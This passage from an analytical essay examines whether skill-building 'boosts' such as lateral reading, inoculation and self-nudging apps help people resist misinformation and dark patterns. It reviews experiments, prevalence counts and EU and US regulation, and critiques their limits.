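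Lateral reading is an example of the third tool, simple decision aids. It comes from a study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 history professors and 25 undergraduates to judge the trustworthiness of information online. The professors and students concentrated on the source itself. The fact-checkers, who did best, soon left an unfamiliar site, opened new tabs and looked up the organisation behind it.

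Kozyreva and colleagues turn lateral reading into a short decision tree with three questions: who is behind the information, what is the evidence, and what do other sources say? If an answer is unsatisfactory, the reader stops and does not share the item. The tree should rely on clues that are hard to fake, because anyone can make a site look professional, and a web address ending in ".org" is little evidence of quality. However, readers usually find the other sources through a search engine, so a biased ranking could still mislead them.

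Inoculation, the fourth tool, prepares people for a manipulation technique before they encounter it. They get a warning, then see a weakened example with an explanation of how the trick works. John Cook and colleagues used an old tobacco advert that cited 20,679 physicians in support of a cigarette brand to try to help people recognise the same "fake experts" technique in a petition against climate science. The petition had 31,000 signatories, 99 per cent of them without expertise in the subject. In the online game *Bad News*, players practise six manipulation techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Inoculation does not protect people from techniques they have never encountered, so teachers and game designers have to keep it up to date.

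Lateral reading and inoculation are mainly defences against false information. Against dark patterns, the paper mostly recommends self-nudging and avoiding certain sources. It offers no training course in recognising them, and in 2025 Herzog and Hertwig still listed dark patterns as an issue for future research. The Center's case for boosts is therefore less developed for manipulative interfaces than for misinformation.

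Companies can also build psychological findings into their own products, an approach that Kozyreva and colleagues call technocognition. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK made readers pass a short quiz on an article before commenting, and WhatsApp let users forward a message to no more than five chats. Such changes reach every user, including those who would never take a course, but only if the company is willing to make them.

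### How common dark patterns are

The best-known early count of dark patterns is from 2019. Kozyreva and colleagues report that Mathur and colleagues used automated methods to search about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or roughly 11 per cent. In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues studied the designs UK websites used to ask for consent to data collection. Only 11.8 per cent of these designs met the minimum requirements of EU data protection law, which include having no pre-ticked boxes and making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

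Regulators have since counted dark patterns themselves. From 29 January to 2 February 2024, officials from 27 consumer protection authorities in 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. Nearly 76 per cent used at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67 per cent used several, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In a parallel review by the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, 26 privacy authorities examined 1,010 websites and apps (GPEN, 2024). *FTC and Consumer Protection Networks Review Use of Dark Patterns*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that officials met at least one dark pattern on about 97 per cent of these when they tried to protect their privacy or find information about it.

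Mathur and colleagues searched shopping sites automatically, whereas the officials examined subscription services, which have more opportunities to make cancelling difficult. The two figures are therefore not evidence that dark patterns spread from 11 to 76 per cent of websites in five years.

The counts are also a poor measure of harm. They show that a design is present, but not how many people bought something they did not want or gave away data they would rather have kept. One dark pattern on a very popular site could affect more people than hundreds on sites with few visitors. In the subscription review, officials counted "possible" dark patterns, and the FTC's announcement included no findings on whether any broke the law. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare what people do with and without a design, and find out whether they regret their choices.

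### What skills can change in three cases

The three cases below are hypothetical. They apply the Center's tools by reasoning, so they are analysis and not experimental results.

The first is a weather app that shares its users' location with advertisers unless they turn this off in a hard-to-find menu. A user who understands defaults might suspect that this one benefits the company, look for the setting and change it. Checking settings could become a habit, but the user must do it for every new app, and an update may move or reset the setting. Many people lack the time or motivation to look, so a course on privacy would not help them much. Even careful users remain exposed, because companies can infer personal information about them from data that other people have shared.

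Only the company or a regulator can protect everyone's location from the start. The best remedy here is a nudge, a default that keeps people's location private unless they opt in to personalised adverts. EU data protection law already demands privacy-friendly defaults, but the consent designs that Nouwens and colleagues examined suggest that such rules achieve little if companies can get around them.

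A skill would be more useful against a false countdown. Suppose a hotel website shows a timer with ten minutes left on an offer, and the timer restarts when it reaches zero. The trick works only if customers hurry. Someone who has learned about it can reload the page, compare prices elsewhere or make it a rule never to book on the first visit, all without the hotel's cooperation.

Customers can't easily tell whether a particular countdown timer is genuine. Some offers do end, and a person who ignores every deadline will sometimes pay more. The seller knows whether the deadline is real, and a regulator can demand evidence and punish false claims. This would also benefit honest sellers, because customers would have more reason to believe their deadlines.

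The last case is a subscription that takes two clicks to start but a phone call during office hours to cancel. Before signing up, a customer can search for other people's experiences with cancelling, which is a form of lateral reading. They can also set a reminder for the day before a free trial ends. Once they have subscribed, skills help much less. The customer knows what they want and can see what the company is doing, but still has to make the call. Telling them they should have been more careful would shift the blame onto them, as critics of boosting fear. The company could solve the problem by adding a cancel button, and a regulator could require one.

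### What the law covers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act already prohibits online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design of their interfaces. However, it does not apply to other online traders, or to practices already covered by the EU's rules on data protection and unfair commercial practices, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

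On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents the Act as a way to tackle unfair online commercial practices. Article 10 would ban all traders from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for some large cross-border violations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the ban would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out, which are similar to the false countdown. The Act would also make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*.

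Companies change their designs faster than governments change their laws, so the proposed Act would contain a blacklist of dark patterns that the Commission could extend without going through the full legislative process. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think it should also cover offline practices. The Act would also ban designs that undermine compliance with its new digital rules.

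The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, and under the current draft its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, people will have to rely on their own skills. The Act could also make those skills more useful. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would add an off switch for addictive features. Self-nudgers could use this switch on services that now give them no such control.

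In the United States, the FTC has used existing law to act on subscriptions. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

### Boosts and AI systems

Herzog and Hertwig also count deepfakes, large language models and algorithmic decision making among the open problems for boosting, citing a 2024 paper by Herzog and Franklin. They say more about how AI could help create boosts. Machine learning often produces models too complex for people to follow, but researchers can also use it to find simple rules that work about as well. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that produced a six-item checklist for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The checklist predicts a return if at least three items apply, such as a stay of eight days or more. It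 was wrong in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for a standard statistical model and 37 per cent for a more complex one that users cannot inspect. A doctor can learn the checklist, see why it gives an answer and use it without a computer. People who simply accept an AI system's recommendation may get an equally accurate prediction, but they do not gain a skill they can use when the system is unavailable or serves someone else's interests.

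## What experiments show about boosts

Researchers have tested boosts in three main ways. Laboratory tests can show whether people learned something. Field trials show whether people behave differently amid the distractions of ordinary life. Records from people who chose to install an app show how motivated users behave, but they don't reliably predict how the app would affect everyone else.

### How long a skill lasts

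Some of the best evidence that a boost can last comes from a 2001 study of natural frequencies by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer. They compared two computer tutorials, one that taught people to turn probabilities into counts and one that taught them to put the same probabilities into Bayes' theorem. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the people who had learned to use counts did better straight after the training and kept the skill longer, with no drop after 15 weeks. Both groups had been taught and had practised, so practice alone cannot explain the difference. The study measured how many test problems people solved, not whether they would think of converting the numbers when a doctor gave them a test result.

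Changing the format without any training helps much less. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that 24 per cent of people solved such problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4 per cent when given probabilities. Since about three-quarters still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, it would help if leaflets stated the answer as well as the counts.

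Herzog and Hertwig describe a randomised trial with an even longer follow-up, in which Odette Wegwarth and colleagues studied patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. Some patients saw a fact box, which sets out a treatment's benefits and harms in absolute numbers. Others used an interactive simulation that let them experience how often opioids cause harm. Both formats improved patients' perception of the risks. Nine months later, patients who had used the simulation were more likely than those who had seen the fact box to have reduced or stopped their opioids, and more of them had taken up other therapies. Improved risk perception was therefore not enough to predict what patients would do.

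In their 2025 review, Herzog and Hertwig write that "very few studies" have examined the long-term effects of boosts, and they cite five examples.

### Spotting adverts aimed at one's personality

The Center's experiments on online manipulation include two on microtargeting, which means tailoring adverts to what a company has inferred about a person. For the first, described in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) recruited 318 women in the UK aged 18 to 40 and analysed the answers of 284 after exclusions. About half of the women answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they ranked against other people. The control group did the same with a questionnaire about how readily they take to technology. All the women then saw ten adverts for beauty products, five written for extraverts and five for introverts,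 and judged whether each was aimed at someone with their personality. Those who had received feedback on their extraversion were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the control group.

The scoring probably explains part of this gap. An answer counted as correct if it matched the woman's questionnaire result, and the researchers had just told the boosted group what that result was. A woman in the control group who thought of herself as quiet, but whose questionnaire result was extravert, would have scored badly even if she understood every advert.

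The second experiment, with 544 participants, partly answers this objection because nobody received feedback before judging the adverts. People who read a description of extraversion and answered the questionnaire were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who answered the unrelated questionnaire. So reflecting on one's own personality helped even without feedback, although not for moderately extraverted people.

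People who only read the description of extraversion were right 72 per cent of the time, hardly more often than those who read an unrelated description (70 per cent). This is a reason to doubt that platforms can protect users just by publishing how they target adverts, though Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues treat the question as open.

Participants judged the adverts within minutes of the questionnaire, and the researchers did not follow them up or test whether people who recognise a targeted advert are less persuaded by it. The instructions also told participants that the adverts targeted personality types, an advantage ordinary users lack. On a real platform, an advertiser might target someone's politics or anxieties instead, and a questionnaire about extraversion would be no help. The experiments therefore establish a short-term boost in recognising adverts targeted at one trait, but not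 a general ability to resist microtargeting.

### Inoculation in the laboratory and on YouTube

Researchers, mostly from outside the Center, have tested inoculation on far more people. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or presenting only two options when there are more. In six randomised experiments, nearly 6,500 people watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique.

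The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages expressed in standard deviations. The effect on recognising the technique ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. At the top of that range, a randomly chosen viewer of the inoculation video would do better than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 68 per cent of the time. With no effect, this would be 50 per cent.

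The videos had a reliable effect on recognition but a weaker one on what people said they would share, which matters because sharing spreads misinformation. In the first five experiments, *d* for sharing ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, and two of the five results were not statistically significant. A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment on emotional language and found effects at least as large as before, including *d* = 0.34 for sharing.

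The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, a random 30 per cent of viewers saw a single question about which technique a headline used. A control group with similar demographics, who had not seen the videos, got the same questions. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than the control group, with an effect size of *h* = 0.09. If half of the control group had answered correctly, 54 or 55 per cent of viewers would have done so.

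The overall effect fell just short of 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. The effect was 0.13 for the video on false choices and 0.05 for the one on emotional language. A smaller effect than in an online study is unsurprising, because participants in those studies are paid to watch, while YouTube users are waiting for another video to start. A few percentage points could still be worthwhile for a cheap advert that reaches millions of people. However, the trial measured recognition within a day, and YouTube does not release the data needed to tell whether people went on to watch or share different things.

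How long the protection lasts depends on the format. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, but the effects of games appeared to fade faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped maintain the effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, similarly reports that effects last at least a week, and up to three months or more with brief reminders. A school or platform that wants lasting protection would therefore need to repeat the lessons.

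### Apps that interrupt

The most widely quoted result for self-nudging comes from one sec, an app that makes users wait before a distracting app opens. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 people for six weeks. The participants chose which apps one sec should interrupt, and they had not used it before, according to Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*. By the end, they were opening those apps 57 per cent less often. They gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts when one sec interrupted them, and made 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first week.

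This field study had no control group of similar people without the app. People tend to install such an app when they are unhappy with their phone use and ready to change it, so some might have cut down anyway. The 57 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of one sec, and it is an even weaker guide to how the app would affect people who don't want it.

Grüning and colleagues also ran a randomised online experiment with 500 people to test which parts of the one sec app work. The option to back out had the strongest effect on how many social media clips people watched. The delay also helped, but the message asking people to reflect did not. This suggests that the app works mainly as a nudge that people apply to themselves.

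Two of the researchers had a stake in the app. Co-author Frederik Riedel is its developer, according to TIME, and one sec describes Grüning as its lead scientist on its web page *Friction will change your behavior*. These ties make an independent trial more desirable, but they don't invalidate the results.

Haliburton and colleagues, again including Riedel and Grüning, later examined records from 1,039 people who already used one sec, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply for about three weeks and then levelled off. The share of attempts that users abandoned also fell. The researchers think people were opening the apps more deliberately, and some users said so in a survey. Another user had got used to the wait and was no longer stopped by it, which would also fit the records.

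They also come only from people who were still using one sec when the researchers invited them to take part, and the figures for later weeks depend on a shrinking group of long-term users. If heavy phone users tend to stop using the app sooner, the average would fall over time even if nobody changed their habits.

About 27 per cent of these users took at least one break of two days or more from one sec. When they came back, their attempts were high at first but dropped again within hours. Haliburton and colleagues infer that the effect does not outlast the use of the app, although they had no data on what people did during the breaks. One survey respondent switched one sec off for holidays, noticed when they were spending hours on short videos, and switched it back on. This suggests that users may gain a lasting sense of when they need the app, even though they still depend on it. That is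 closer to what Hertwig means by self-nudging than a permanent drop in screen time would be.

A small randomised trial of another app, Wellspent, did include a control group, comparing 35 people who had the app with 35 who did not over three weeks. Wellspent interrupts users when they exceed a time limit they have set. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people with Wellspent spent less time on their most problematic social media apps, but their self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to control their behaviour, did not improve significantly. A trial this small could easily miss a modest gain, and confidence is not the same as skill. Even so, people's behaviour changed without clear evidence that they had become better at controlling it themselves.

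*Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested nudges built from the iPhone's own settings, and participants began returning to their old patterns of use after a few days.

### Resisting dark patterns

There is very little evidence that boosts help people resist dark patterns. Herzog and Hertwig describe no trial in which the Center taught people to resist them, and the closest experiments mostly test changes to the interface.

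The Decision Lab's *When Friction Is a Design Feature, Not a Flaw* describes an experiment by Zac and colleagues, who built a mock trading website and recruited more than 2,500 British adults. Participants thought they were evaluating the site's design. Partway through, a special offer popped up with one of three dark patterns, such as a visually emphasised "accept" button. The researchers tested whether some groups were easier to manipulate than others and whether adding friction would weaken the effect. The Decision Lab concludes that everyone is vulnerable and that even small obstacles can help.

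If that is right, people's existing knowledge and education offer little protection. But Zac and colleagues did not train anyone, so we cannot know from their experiment whether a course would have helped. The experiment is better evidence for making companies add a step before a purchase than for teaching customers to be careful.

Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Nudging Users Towards Conscious Social Media Use*, combine nudging and boosting by using nudges to help people recognise the designs that a social network uses to hold their attention. To show that these nudges are a long-term boost, researchers would have to remove them and test whether people still recognise similar designs in a different app. They would also have to test whether recognition changes behaviour, because people can press a button they know is manipulative.

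### Boosts and nudges in the same trial

The fairest way to compare a boost with a nudge is to test both in the same trial. Herzog and Hertwig cite five such trials, including a 2019 study by Franklin and colleagues. Of these, only a 2023 study by Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff and a hand hygiene trial by van Roekel and colleagues also appear among their examples of long-term studies.

In a four-week trial published in 2022, Van Roekel and colleagues tested a nudge and a boost with nurses on three hospital wards. The nudge reframed a message about hand hygiene, while the boost improved nurses' understanding of infection risks. Both made nurses follow the hygiene rules more often. The nudge had a stronger immediate effect, but the effect of the boost remained stable for a week after the researchers removed it.

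The reversibility test predicts this pattern, and the data come from real wards. But the researchers called the finding tentative. With only three wards, a strict head nurse or an outbreak on one of them could make an intervention look better or worse than it is. One week is also too short to show that nurses had acquired a lasting habit.

A 2023 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that it isn't necessary to choose between nudging and boosting. They asked people what they would order from a hypothetical food delivery service, and compared standard nudges, such as a sustainable default and labels, with measures meant to give people more agency. The most effective measure combined the two approaches by first asking people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then giving them the most environmentally friendly order as the default. Such combinations, called "nudge plus",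 encourage reflection without necessarily teaching a skill. The experiment measured intentions, not what people actually bought or ate.

Whether boosts do better than nudges also depends on how well nudges work, which is disputed. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, first published in 2021, found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments and leave out failures. They estimated an average effect of 0.04 and concluded that there was "no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias".

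Some nudges can work even if the average effect is close to zero, because the studies covered everything from reminders to defaults. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that the evidence for some forms of choice architecture is robust, and they cite a 2019 meta-analysis of defaults by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which showed no signs of publication bias. Maier's reanalysis therefore casts doubt on general claims about nudging but is a poor argument against automatic pension enrolment, which is a default.

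Publication bias could inflate the results for boosts too. Much of the evidence for them comes from single studies by people who designed the boost or favour the approach. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods in advance, reduces this risk. The microtargeting experiments and the inoculation studies were preregistered.

### Measuring competence as well as behaviour

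A nurse may wash their hands more often because they understand infection better, because a poster reminded them, or because they know someone is counting how often they do it. Only the first reason involves a new competence. Herzog and Hertwig therefore recommend that trials measure competence as well as behaviour, so that researchers can tell whether a boost works by building competence, as intended.

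For an app like one sec, researchers could randomly assign people to use the app alone, to use it and take a lesson on why delays and defaults influence them, or to do neither. After two months, they would remove the app and see who finds another way to limit distractions, including on a service they had not used before. If the people who took the lesson did better than those who had only the app, that would be good evidence that the lesson taught them a skill.

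A test of knowledge alone would not be enough either. Herzog and Hertwig note that doctors may learn a simple decision tree in training and then not use it with patients. They suggest having doctors plan when and how they will use the tree and anticipate what might get in the way. They also think a slightly less accurate tree could lead to better decisions in practice if it is easier to learn and doctors use it more reliably.
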